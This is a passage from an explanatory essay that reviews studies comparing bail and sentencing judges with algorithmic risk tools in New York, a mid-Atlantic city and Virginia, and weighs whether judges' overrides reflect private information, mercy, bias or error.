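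This inference looks weak because the Philadelphia judges may have followed the guidelines to protect themselves from blame, as Albright suggests Kentucky's judges did, even if their earlier decisions reflected real concern for defendants' families.

### A model that imitates the judges

To find out why judges misranked defendants, the researchers trained a second model on the same recorded facts to predict the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behaviour. The model estimates how likely judges are to jail a person with a given age, charge and record, so it summarises the judges' habits. Psychologists have used this technique, called "judgmental bootstrapping", since at least 1971.

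Each decision then has two parts, the judge's habit and any departure from it. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with clean records and jails 10 of them. She also sees 100 who have missed court before and jails 60. A model that imitates her, set to jail 70 people, would choose all 70 from the second group, because she usually jails people in that group. The judge made exceptions, jailing 10 people with clean records and freeing some people the model would have jailed. If she had good private information, such as a relative's promise to drive the defendant to court, her exceptions should improve on her habits, and more of the people she released would return to court than of those the model released.

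The opposite happened. Kleinberg and colleagues again started with the people the most lenient judges released and compared three ways of choosing which of them to jail. The figures below are for the second most lenient group of judges.

| Who or what picks the extra people to jail | Extra jailing needed for 9.9% fewer missed appearances | Fewer missed appearances from 6.6 points of extra jailing |
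|---|---|---|
| The judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| The model imitating judges | 4.7 points | 13.4% |
| The algorithm predicting missed court dates | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

The model outperformed the judges it was trained to imitate, although it had less information about each defendant. One possible explanation is that averaging over many judges cancels out their individual errors. To test this, the researchers trained separate models, each on the cases of a single judge who had heard at least 5,000. These models also outperformed the judges' actual decisions, so averaging across judges cannot fully explain the result.

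Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded factors that influence judges, which may include the judge's mood and the defendant's appearance, are mostly noise. Judges see more than the data contain, but on average they would have predicted court appearance better if they had consistently followed their own usual practice. This is probably the strongest evidence in the New York study against the idea that overrides reflect private information. However, it concerns the average departure from that practice, so a few judges, or a few kinds of exception, could still be well informed.

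However, "noise" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the debate. This test, like any test of accuracy, cannot separate noise from mercy. If the judge in the example frees some defendants because they are single parents, the model cannot learn this habit, even if she follows it consistently, because the data do not show who is a parent. But mercy would not explain why she jailed the 10 people with clean records.

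The researchers withheld race from the model, so if a judge treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same record, part of that bias would look like unexplained departures from her habits. The model can also reproduce bias if judges rely on a recorded fact that is more common in one racial group, so the judges' habits may be unfair even if the model predicts better than they do.

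### Mistakes about the current charge

The imitation model still did much worse than the algorithm trained on outcomes, so the judges' habits themselves contained errors. Judges were fairly consistent with low-risk defendants. Among high-risk defendants, the imitation model predicted jail for some and release for others whose chance of missing court was about the same. Judges therefore did not weigh the recorded facts according to how those facts predict behaviour, and Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges gave too little weight to factors such as prior criminal record.

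According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the New York findings show "current offense bias", in which judges treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the new charge is minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it is serious. A judge with this bias would often override a tool like the PSA, whose score depends little on the current charge. She would be lenient to a shoplifter with a long history of missed hearings and harsh to a first-time defendant accused of robbery. The shoplifter's release might look like mercy in the court's records even if the judge had misjudged the risk.

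A judge might also care about the seriousness of the charge, apart from the risk of flight. She may know that a man accused of robbery is likely to return to court and still feel that he should not be released on the same terms as someone accused of shoplifting. New York law did not call for this reasoning, but she would not be misjudging the risk. Researchers have to account for such aims before they can show that judges make mistakes.

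### Testing for mistakes when judges' aims are unknown

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test for this problem and applied it to the New York cases. The test assumes that judges may have any private information and may care about some of the defendant's characteristics for reasons other than risk. It then looks for decisions that no such judge could have made if her predictions were accurate.

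Suppose a judge is more lenient towards the young, with a higher risk threshold for defendants up to 25 than for older ones. Within the younger group, she should release everyone whose risk is below the threshold and jail the rest. So even the young defendants she releases with the worst records should miss court no more often than the young defendants with the best records among those she jails would have. If the first set misses court 45% of the time and the second would have missed it at most 30% of the time, neither a threshold nor anything she saw in the courtroom can explain her decisions, since accurate private information would have led her to release different people.

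The 30% in this invented example is an upper limit. Rambachan gets such limits by looking at lenient judges, who release some defendants a stricter judge would detain. How those defendants behave after release limits how many of the stricter judge's detainees could have been bad risks.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports results for the 25 judges with the most cases, who decided 243,118 between them. It runs the test under four assumptions about what judges care about besides risk: nothing, race, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony. At least five of the 25 judges (20%) made systematic prediction mistakes. They typically reacted too little to differences in risk, treating defendants with good and bad records too much alike.

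A judge who deliberately goes easier on the young can look like a poor predictor, so it matters to allow for age. The finding of at least 20% held under all the assumptions, so neither leniency towards the young nor severity towards people charged with felonies is enough to explain the mistakes.

If a judge could have a separate reason for every defendant, any set of decisions would be consistent with accurate predictions. Rambachan therefore has to assume that judges' aims depend only on the listed characteristics, and that everything else, including family circumstances, affects only their estimates of risk. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that this assumption could produce a false alarm. Suppose that defendants with sick relatives are more likely to miss court, and that the judge also thinks it is worse to jail them. If the judge released them for that second reason, the decision would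 look like a prediction mistake. Neither this test nor the imitation model, therefore, rules out mercy for reasons the court never recorded.

If the test's assumptions hold, a judge who fails it has made mistakes. The 20% figure is a minimum because judges who pass may also have made mistakes; passing shows only that some combination of aims and private information could justify their decisions. This helps explain the contrast with the earlier study, in which Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm outperformed every one of the 25 busiest judges. But they had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done, and they measured success by missed court dates.

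Rambachan and Ludwig estimate that replacing the judges who make systematic mistakes with a statistical rule would do at least as well as leaving them in place, under a range of views about how many missed court dates justify jailing one person. Replacing every judge's decisions could make results better or worse, depending partly on how much one dislikes jail compared with missed hearings. The effect is uncertain because the data only put limits on what jailed defendants would have done if released, and because the other judges may be making good use of information that a rule based only on records would ignore. All these estimates predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges may set bail.

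### What a defendant's face adds

None of these New York studies could identify the unrecorded factors that influence judges. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) looked for such factors by training a model to predict detention from only the pixels of defendants' mugshots. The model accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation in detention that they could predict, but much of what judges do is hard to predict. Their data come from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, so the findings may not carry over to New York.

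A defendant's face still mattered a good deal. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants whose photographs looked most likely to lead to jail and the quarter whose photographs looked least likely to. By comparison, the difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points. Age, sex, race and skin colour explained little of the face's effect, and so did features that psychologists already study, such as how trustworthy or dominant a face looks.

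To find out what the model had learned, the researchers digitally altered photographs to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention and asked ordinary people to describe what changed. Their descriptions identified two features. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed and those with fuller, heavier faces. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters, and by 7 percentage points between the heaviest and least heavy faces.

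These are correlations, so something else about well-groomed defendants might explain their treatment. Ludwig and Mullainathan found no sign that the two features stood in for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which volunteers acted as judges, reading criminal records beside randomly altered photographs. Like the real judges, the volunteers were more likely to jail defendants whose photographs made them look less groomed or thinner-faced. This makes a direct effect of appearance more plausible, although volunteers may not decide as judges do.

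Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether differences in risk could explain the influence of defendants' faces on judges' decisions, and tentatively concluded that the influence mostly reflects judicial error. A judge might argue that grooming provides information missing from the record, because a neat defendant has a settled life and will return to court. This argument would hold if well-groomed defendants missed court less often than others with the same record.

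If Ludwig and Mullainathan are right, the effect of appearance on judges' decisions is better described as bias than as noise. Kleinberg and colleagues would count it as noise, because appearance affects decisions without improving predictions. But a model can forecast the effect from a photograph, so it is not random. People who look dishevelled are systematically worse off than equally risky people who do not, even though they are not a group that discrimination law usually covers. Judges may not know that they do this. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that even practitioners in a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

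## Comparing 62 bail judges with the algorithm they overrode

Angelova and colleagues could study overrides directly because judges in the mid-Atlantic city they studied saw an algorithm's advice. They examined 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. About 90% of the judges chose whom to release less accurately than the algorithm would have, and about 10% more accurately. The study was published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. Its headline percentages are the same as in the 2023 working paper, which is the source of the more detailed figures.

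### Decisions made from a report

The city's tool works much like the PSA, but it also counts whether the person is on probation or parole. Anyone with the worst new-arrest score gets a recommendation of detention, whatever their other score. The rest get a recommendation of release with no conditions (25% of cases), regular phone check-ins (11%) or in-person check-ins (48%). The recommendations never include money bail.

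The judge receives a report containing the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. It also contains private information, including the defendant's race, sex and address and a detailed description of the charges. A pretrial officer can list aggravating factors, most often a perceived threat to other people. With a supervisor's approval, the officer can also advise the judge to depart from the recommendation. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always advising detention.

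Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing starts. The defendant then appears by video from the jail, generally for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asks no questions. Prosecutors almost never attend, and public defenders say little of substance. This helps the researchers, who could read the same reports, but it also means they tested judicial discretion in a court where judges have very little to go on. A judge who questions the defendant or hears from a relative might have better private information than these judges did.

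### How many overrides were lenient

| Algorithm's recommendation | Cases | Judge followed it | Judge overrode it | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 28,208 released | 3,784 jailed (harsh) | 12% |
| Detention | 5,863 | 2,721 jailed | 3,142 released (lenient) | 54% |

The judges' harsh overrides slightly outnumbered their lenient ones, at 10.0% of all cases compared with 8.3%. Altogether, 642 more people stayed in jail than the algorithm had recommended. The override rates alone make the judges look lenient, since they rejected more than half of the detention recommendations and about one in eight of the release recommendations. But the algorithm recommended detention in only about 16% of cases, so there were far more release recommendations to override.

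Judges may not have intended some of these overrides. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant who pays money bail as released and one who cannot pay as detained. Suppose a judge sets bail at $5,000 for two people, who must each put down 10%, or $500, to be released. If a man the tool rated high risk borrows the money and goes home, that counts as a lenient override. If a woman the tool rated low risk cannot find the money and stays in jail, that counts as a harsh one. The judge may have expected the man to stay in jail and the woman to go home.

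Of the lenient overrides, 82% were releases on money bail. High-risk defendants went free without having to pay in only about one in six, or roughly 530 cases over nearly three and a half years. Most of these overrides were therefore not simple acts of leniency, although a judge who pitied someone might still set a low bail.

Poverty may also explain some harsh overrides. Of the people jailed against the algorithm's advice, 13% were homeless and 17% had no telephone, compared with 3% and 7% of those released as recommended. Judges may have doubted that people without a home or a phone would come back to court, or such people may have been unable to pay bail. In nearly a third of harsh overrides, the judge had conflicting official advice, because a pretrial officer had advised departing from the algorithm's recommendation.

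### Estimating the algorithm's misconduct rate

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who releases 84.5% of defendants, the algorithm recommends releasing the same share, so she should be compared with a court that follows every recommendation. Nobody knows how such a court would have fared, because judges jailed 3,784 of the people it would have released.

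The court runs day and night, with about 60 judges in rotation, and a defendant comes before whichever judge is on duty. The researchers compared judges within the same kinds of shift and period, and found that strict and lenient judges saw defendants with similar records. So the defendants whom the algorithm would release should be about equally risky, on average, whichever judge they saw.

Suppose that, within this group, one judge releases 80% and sees misconduct from 12% of those released. A second releases 90% and sees 13%, and a third releases 95% and sees 13.5%. The misconduct rate rises by one point for every ten points of extra release, so a judge who released the whole group would see about 14%, which is the group's average risk, including the people whom other judges jailed. Real judges' rates do not fall exactly on a line, so the researchers fitted one through all 62 and estimated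 a misconduct rate of 13.8% at 100% release. Many judges released nearly everyone in the group, so the line did not have to extend far beyond the data.

They then repeated the exercise for stricter and more lenient cut-offs on the new-arrest score, to cover the range of judges' release rates.

| Share of defendants the algorithm would release | Estimated misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
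| 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 84.5% | 13.8% |
| 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

A judge who released 80% of defendants did worse than the algorithm if more than about 13.0% of those released committed misconduct. For release rates between two cut-offs, the researchers drew a straight line between the estimates. The bottom row also gives the result of releasing people at random. Those released would be of average risk, so the misconduct rate would be 14.7% at any release rate.

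At these release rates, the algorithm has only a small advantage over choosing defendants at random: 0.9 percentage points when 84.5% are released. A court that releases more than four in five defendants has to release most of the risky ones, so even a good ranking cannot do much better than random choice.

Finally, the researchers adjusted for luck, since some judges had decided only a hundred or so cases. In the raw data, about 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The adjustment moves each uncertain estimate towards that of the average judge, who also did worse. This raises the share to 90%, with a standard error of 6 points. The 90% is therefore an estimate for the group, not a count of individual judges. A different adjustment method gave 92%.

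### How the judges compared

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been had the algorithm chosen whom to release at the same release rates. That is about 15% more misconduct, or around 300 additional offences a year.

The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, but lenient judges did not have higher misconduct rates among the people they released than strict judges did. This suggests that the judges ranked defendants' risk differently from one another. If they had agreed about who was risky, the additional people lenient judges released would have been riskier, and those judges' misconduct rates would have been higher.

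In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) similarly found that judges who usually followed recommendations to release freed more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, yet defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Judges often departed from the recommendations because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. Anwar and colleagues conclude that judges could have made fewer of these harsh overrides without affecting public safety.

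Angelova and colleagues claim that 69% of judges did worse than a coin flip. Among people whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. On these figures, the people in jail would have been less likely, on average, to commit misconduct than the people released. Releasing everyone would still have raised the total from about 13 cases per 100 defendants to about 15, because more people would have been free.

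The claim that most judges did worse than chance is much less secure than the claim that most did worse than the algorithm. The estimate of 14.7% has a standard error of 1 percentage point, nearly as large as the difference on which the claim depends. The share of judges doing worse than chance drops to 41% without the adjustment for shifts, and to 20% if the researchers count only missed court dates, while the share doing worse than the algorithm stays between 74% and 98% in all their main checks.

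The city's tool could also be improved. The researchers trained a machine-learning model of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues used, and it achieved a misconduct rate 0.4 points lower than the tool's. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95% when this model replaced the tool in the comparison.

The differences between judges do seem to reflect skill. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After adjusting for statistical noise, they found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the two halves, where 1 would mean that earlier performance perfectly predicted later performance.

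### What the better judges did differently

To find out why some judges did better, the researchers divided them into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges. They labeled a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the algorithm, so the high-skill group includes some judges who probably did slightly worse too. On average, though, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. Some of that gap must be luck, because the researchers used the same results to sort the judges and to compare the groups.

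The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges and released about the same share of defendants at each risk score, so deferring to the algorithm does not explain their success. Both groups also treated the recorded facts alike. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone else with the same score.

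The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group from the recorded facts, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. The two models performed almost equally, both slightly worse than the algorithm. But the high-skill judges' actual decisions led to a misconduct rate 1.7 points lower than their model's, while the low-skill judges' decisions led to a rate 2.8 points higher than their model's. In New York, judges' departures from their usual practice made their decisions worse on average. Here that was true of most judges, but a minority improved their decisions by departing from it. This is good evidence that some judges have useful private information.

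The researchers had more trouble identifying that information. Among people with the same score and recorded facts, low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges, although such an address is a weak predictor of risk. Low-skill judges also gave less weight to a charge of violence against an adult, which does help predict misconduct. Yet the gap between the groups hardly changed when the researchers added these and the other facts they had coded from the reports to their models. The high-skill judges apparently noticed something useful that the researchers had not coded, perhaps in the descriptions of the charges.

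Low-skill and high-skill judges also set different conditions for defendants with the same risk score. Low-skill judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to require money bail. High-skill judges were more likely to order supervision (by 12.8 points), treatment for drug or alcohol problems (9.3 points) or no contact with the victim (7.2 points). Angelova and colleagues suggest that money bail leads to mistakes because the report doesn't show what a defendant can afford.

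These judges may instead be skilled at choosing conditions that help defendants. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it for the right people will have a lower misconduct rate even if she predicts risk no better than her colleagues. That would still be a valuable use of discretion.

The researchers also surveyed the judges about how much each of 19 factors mattered when they decided whether to require money bail, and 28 answered the relevant questions. High-skill judges were less likely to give weight to demographic facts, mainly race, and more likely to give weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources. With only 28 judges, these differences are borderline statistically significant. The survey also did not ask whether a factor counted for or against requiring bail, so a judge who said that race mattered may have meant that she tried to correct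 for it.

Past work in law enforcement was the only personal characteristic clearly linked to judges' performance. Former police officers were 25 points less likely than other judges to be in the high-skill group, and their misconduct rates were about 2.5 points higher relative to the algorithm's. Experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor showed no clear relationship. The researchers speculate that police work trains people to decide quickly without considering alternatives. According to an article in Inquest, judges who used to be police officers or prosecutors are more likely to detain defendants and set higher bail in New York's violent felony cases. But that finding is about severity, and a severe judge can still rank defendants accurately.

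### Accuracy and racial fairness

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges give up some accuracy for the sake of racial fairness, for example by releasing more Black defendants than the scores suggest. For each judge, they estimated the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About two-thirds of the judges had a larger gap than the algorithm would have produced, and a third had a smaller one.

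Judges with smaller racial gaps were more likely to be in the high-skill group, and each additional point of disparity went with a 16-point lower chance of belonging to it. The researchers conclude that the better judges tended to beat the algorithm on fairness as well as accuracy. But the relationship between disparity and skill disappears when they replace the two groups with a continuous measure of performance. It is reasonable to conclude that low-skill judges were not trading accuracy for fairness, but the claim that accuracy and fairness go together needs more evidence.

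### After an unrelated violent arrest

The clearest evidence of what drives some harsh overrides comes from chance events. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a homicide, a rape or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person. The case gives the judge almost no information about the next defendant, who is unconnected to it.

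Angelova and colleagues followed 51 judges before and after the first such case each of them heard. Over the next four shifts, the judges' release rate was 5.4 percentage points lower than before. The effect was largest in the second shift and had disappeared by the fourth. It came from the low-skill judges, whose release rate was down about 12 points at its lowest, according to a chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The high-skill judges did not react, although the difference between the groups falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

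Most of the additional detentions were harsh overrides, in which judges detained people the algorithm had recommended for release. Misconduct among those released did not noticeably fall, though this estimate is imprecise. If the judges had learned something real about risk, they would probably also have kept acting on it for more than a few shifts.

Kahneman and his co-authors would call this occasion noise, because a defendant's outcome depended on what the judge had happened to hear that week. It was also bias, because release rates dropped by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. A frightening case apparently made judges more suspicious of people who, in their minds, resembled those arrested for violent crimes.

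These overrides were harsh, and the reason for them had nothing to do with the defendant, so mercy cannot explain them.

### Whether mercy explains the results

The lenient overrides are harder to interpret. Of the people released against the algorithm's recommendation, 29% committed misconduct, compared with 14% of those released in line with it. A judge might point out that the other 71% did not, and say she accepted the risk for someone whose life jail would have ruined. Angelova and colleagues treat such aims as outside the law, so a judge who "underperformed" in their results may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly and pursued one of those aims.

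They tried to separate these possibilities by repeating the comparison within groups of defendants. A judge who is deliberately lenient towards the young can look like a poor predictor across all her cases, but she applies the same threshold to every young defendant. If she predicts well, she should do at least as well as the algorithm within that group.

| Group of defendants | Share of judges doing worse than the algorithm |
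|---|---|
| Aged 25 or under | 84% |
| Aged 26 or over | 90% |
| White | 92% |
| Non-white | 80% |
| Up to 12 years of schooling | 94% |
| More than 12 years of schooling | 74% |
| Felony charge | 78% |
| No felony charge | 81% |

In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Leniency towards young or less educated defendants, or those on minor charges, therefore cannot explain most of the results, nor can an effort to release more non-white defendants.

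When the researchers counted only arrests for violent crime, 94% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, so the judges were not accepting missed hearings in order to prevent violence. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% did worse.

These checks are a weak test for mercy based on reasons the data don't record. Angelova and colleagues mention family and employment among judges' possible aims, but they compare groups defined by race, age, education and charge. A judge who frees parents of small children would free them in all eight groups and look like a poor predictor in each.

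Mercy of this kind would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. With 83 releases per 100 defendants, a difference of 2.4 points means about two more cases of misconduct. Suppose a merciful judge frees a parent with a 30% risk and jails someone with a 10% risk, keeping her release rate the same. Each such swap adds 0.2 expected cases, so she would need ten per 100 defendants. The judges made only about eight lenient overrides per 100, and most of those required money. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that hidden mercy could explain at most part of the gap. It also wouldn't explain why the judge jailed safer people instead of releasing more.

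The court's procedure makes widespread mercy even less likely. Nussbaum's merciful judge studies each case closely, but these judges usually decided before they had seen the defendant. The facts the researchers took from the reports include homelessness, mental illness and danger to others, but not remorse or a sick parent. Some judges may have shown mercy to defendants who were mentally ill, but they would seldom have learned much about a defendant's family or regrets before deciding.

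### Overrides before an election

If judges override the algorithm leniently on principle, their overrides should not depend on how soon they face the voters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this with bail judges who run in competitive partisan elections. The data cover 38,953 cases between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for re-election in 2017 and 38 were not. The researchers compared how the two groups' decisions changed from one quarter to the next, so that anything affecting the whole court, such as a rise in crime, would cancel out.

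Just before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards, they went back to releasing these defendants as before. Some people who stayed in jail would therefore probably have gone home if they had been arrested a few months later.

This could mean that the usual lenient overrides had no firm principle behind them, or equally that judges had good reasons for leniency but were afraid to act on them when voters were paying attention. Following official advice may also have protected them from blame, as Albright suggests it did in Kentucky. Either way, judges' decisions depended partly on the risk to their careers. The additional detention did little for public safety, since rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

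## Virginia's sentencing tool and leniency towards young defendants

Bail judges may lawfully consider little besides risk, so leniency for any other reason is hard to tell from a mistake. Sentencing judges may also consider an offender's blame, which makes principled leniency easier to recognise. The best evidence comes from Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), a study of how Virginia judges used a tool meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. They concluded that judges systematically departed from the tool's advice, apparently because they had aims other than preventing crime. Their 2019 working paper of the same title gives more detail, and the published article's *Online Appendix* (2023) updates many of the figures.

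### How the tool works

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required prisoners to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, legislators set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and chose risk assessment to select them. The state's new Sentencing Commission piloted a tool in six court circuits and introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002. Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines for this purpose, according to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review.

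The Commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find which facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years. The resulting score is the sum of points for the type of offence, age, sex, employment, marital status, recent arrests and criminal record. The tool applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. The Commission set a cutoff meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter.

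A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheet and, if the defendant scores below the cutoff, ticks the box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet. This recommendation, known as diversion, means probation or something similar. For someone facing more than 12 months in prison, it can also mean a shorter term in jail. Without a tick, the ordinary guidelines apply.

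Diverting someone without a tick is therefore a lenient override, and jailing someone with a tick is usually a harsh one. Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, but judges must give a written reason for any sentence outside them. With a tick, diversion complies with the guidelines, but so does jail, so judges can make a harsh override without explaining it but generally have to justify a lenient one.

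Prosecutors share responsibility for many of these decisions. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the judge often only approves a sentence that the two sides have agreed on. Stevenson and Doleac refer to "judges" for short, and argue that lawyers consider what the judge will accept when they bargain. Even so, some of the leniency they found may have come from prosecutors.

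### Youth as a risk factor and a reason for leniency

Being under 30 adds 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more past terms in jail or prison add only nine. On those two items alone, a 22-year-old who has never been locked up scores worse than a 50-year-old who has served five terms. The Commission weighted age heavily because young people reoffend more often, and nearly every risk tool does the same.

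Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Young people are more impulsive than older adults and more easily led by friends, and their brains are still developing, so many lawyers consider them less to blame. Many will also grow out of crime without being punished. Every state has a separate justice system for people below a certain age, usually 18, and several have gentler rules for adults under 21 or 25. The tradition doesn't extend to people in their late twenties, so Stevenson and Doleac defined "young" as under 23.

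Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, argue that a judge can weigh these two sides of youth against each other only if she knows how much age has contributed to the score. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, points out that Virginia publishes its tool. A judge could therefore look up the 13 points, but the cover sheet shows only whether the box is ticked. A judge who sees an unticked box beside a 20-year-old's name might assume that he has a worrying record, when his age has put his score above the cutoff.

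### How judges responded to the recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the recommendation changed sentences by comparing defendants just either side of the cutoff. Defendants one point below it are much like those one point above, except that only those below have the box ticked, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff is probably due to the tick. This reasoning would fail if officers adjusted scores to get particular people below the cutoff, but the researchers found no jump there in age, race, sex, recent convictions or recommended sentence.

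A diversion recommendation reduced the chance of incarceration by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 80%. Sentences were about 23% longer just above the cutoff than just below it. In the published appendix, the difference is 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of just under 11 months.

Judges still overrode the tool often. They followed 44% of its diversion recommendations, jailing or imprisoning about 2,200 of the 3,943 people recommended for diversion in the researchers' sample. They also diverted about 1,200, or 16%, of the 7,598 people without a recommendation. Virginia's judges, like the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, made more harsh overrides than lenient ones.

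The tool's influence also faded. The jump at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of recommended defendants who received diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have tried the tool and learned little from it, or the effects of novelty and training may have worn off.

### Effects on incarceration and reoffending

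Comparing people near the cutoff shows what a tick does, but not whether the tool changed sentencing overall. To find that out, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the tool's introduction for defendants who were eligible for it and defendants who were not. They estimated the tool's effect as the change among eligible defendants minus the change among ineligible defendants. For example, if the share sent to jail fell from 80% to 78% among eligible defendants and also fell by two points among ineligible defendants, something else probably caused both changes.

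By this measure the tool did not reduce incarceration. The published appendix estimates a rise of 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Since a ticked box made diversion more likely for people below the cutoff, judges must have become harsher with people above it. They seem to have read an unticked box as a warning, although the Commission designed the tool only to recommend leniency.

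Judges reacted similarly to a separate tool for sex offences, which Virginia introduced in July 2001. Depending on the score, the tool raises the top of the guidelines range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and it never recommends a lighter sentence. Defendants just above the first threshold received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. Yet after the tool's introduction, the average sentence for rape fell by about 24%, and the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points.

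In a separate article in the University of Toronto Law Journal, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) found that sentences for sexual assault rose instead. They attribute the difference to the rules, which raised the minimum sentence for sexual assault but only the maximum for rape. Judges in rape cases could still go lower, and the researchers suggest that a low score gave them an excuse if the offender committed another crime. Several Virginia judges told them that releasing the wrong person is worse for a judge's career than jailing the wrong one. Albright gave a similar explanation for Kentucky's bail judges. The effects on sentences in Virginia and release in Kentucky are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, some judges had already wanted to be more lenient but were afraid to be.

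The nonviolent tool did not detectably reduce reoffending, although judges were jailing more high scorers and fewer low scorers, which could have prevented crime even without reducing incarceration. In the 2019 version, the share of eligible defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about 1 percentage point. In the published appendix, the rise is 0.8 points, which could be chance. Stevenson wrote in January 2024, when announcing the accepted article, that the results ruled out even small declines. The appendix's margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 0.3 points in new convictions, but a fall of up to 1 point in new felony charges remains possible.

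Stevenson and Doleac attribute this disappointing result partly to leniency towards the young. If judges are reluctant to jail the people most likely to reoffend, better information about risk cannot prevent much crime. Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether the result arose because prison makes people more likely to offend, and found no sign of this. Defendants just above the cutoff, who were jailed more often and for longer, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than those just below it.

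A simpler explanation is that the tool was weak and judges changed little in response to it. Its AUC was 0.579, not much better than a coin flip's 0.5. The researchers' machine-learning model used more information, including race, but reached only 0.591. Sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest. Changes of that size, based on such poor predictions, would probably not have reduced crime much even if judges had treated young defendants like everyone else. The researchers did not simulate how much crime full compliance would have prevented, so nobody knows how many later offences resulted from the leniency.

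### Leniency at the same score

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines to find out whom judges spared. The figures below are from the 2019 version and are percentage-point differences in the chance of diversion.

| | Share diverted | Under 23, compared with older | Women, compared with men | Black, compared with other defendants |
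|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for diversion | 44% | +6.9 | +4.0 | −1.5 (could be chance) |
| Not recommended | 16% | +6.5 | +3.8 | −2.9 |

Young defendants were more likely to receive diversion whether or not the tool recommended it. In the published appendix, defendants under 23 also received sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants who had the same score and guidelines sentence and came before the same judge. This gap therefore can't be due to lenient judges seeing more young people.

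However, since youth adds 13 points, a 22-year-old and a 50-year-old can have the same score only if the 22-year-old does better on something else, such as criminal record or employment. A judge who ignored age would therefore look lenient towards the young in this comparison. Matching defendants on the guidelines sentence, which depends on the offence and the record, removes only part of the problem. The results show that judges did not count youth against defendants as heavily as the tool did, but they are weaker evidence that judges counted it in defendants' favour.

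### What full compliance would have done

Stevenson and Doleac repeated their before-and-after comparison separately for younger and older defendants. They found that the tool nevertheless raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by about 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Estimates in the published appendix range from 3.9 to 4.9 points, depending on the years and the comparison group.

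The researchers simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. In the 2019 version, young defendants' relative chance of incarceration rose by 15 points instead of 4. The published article reaches the same general conclusion, that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. The size of both effects depends on how "following the tool" is defined, because the Commission never specified what should happen to people above the cutoff. The appendix tests four definitions.

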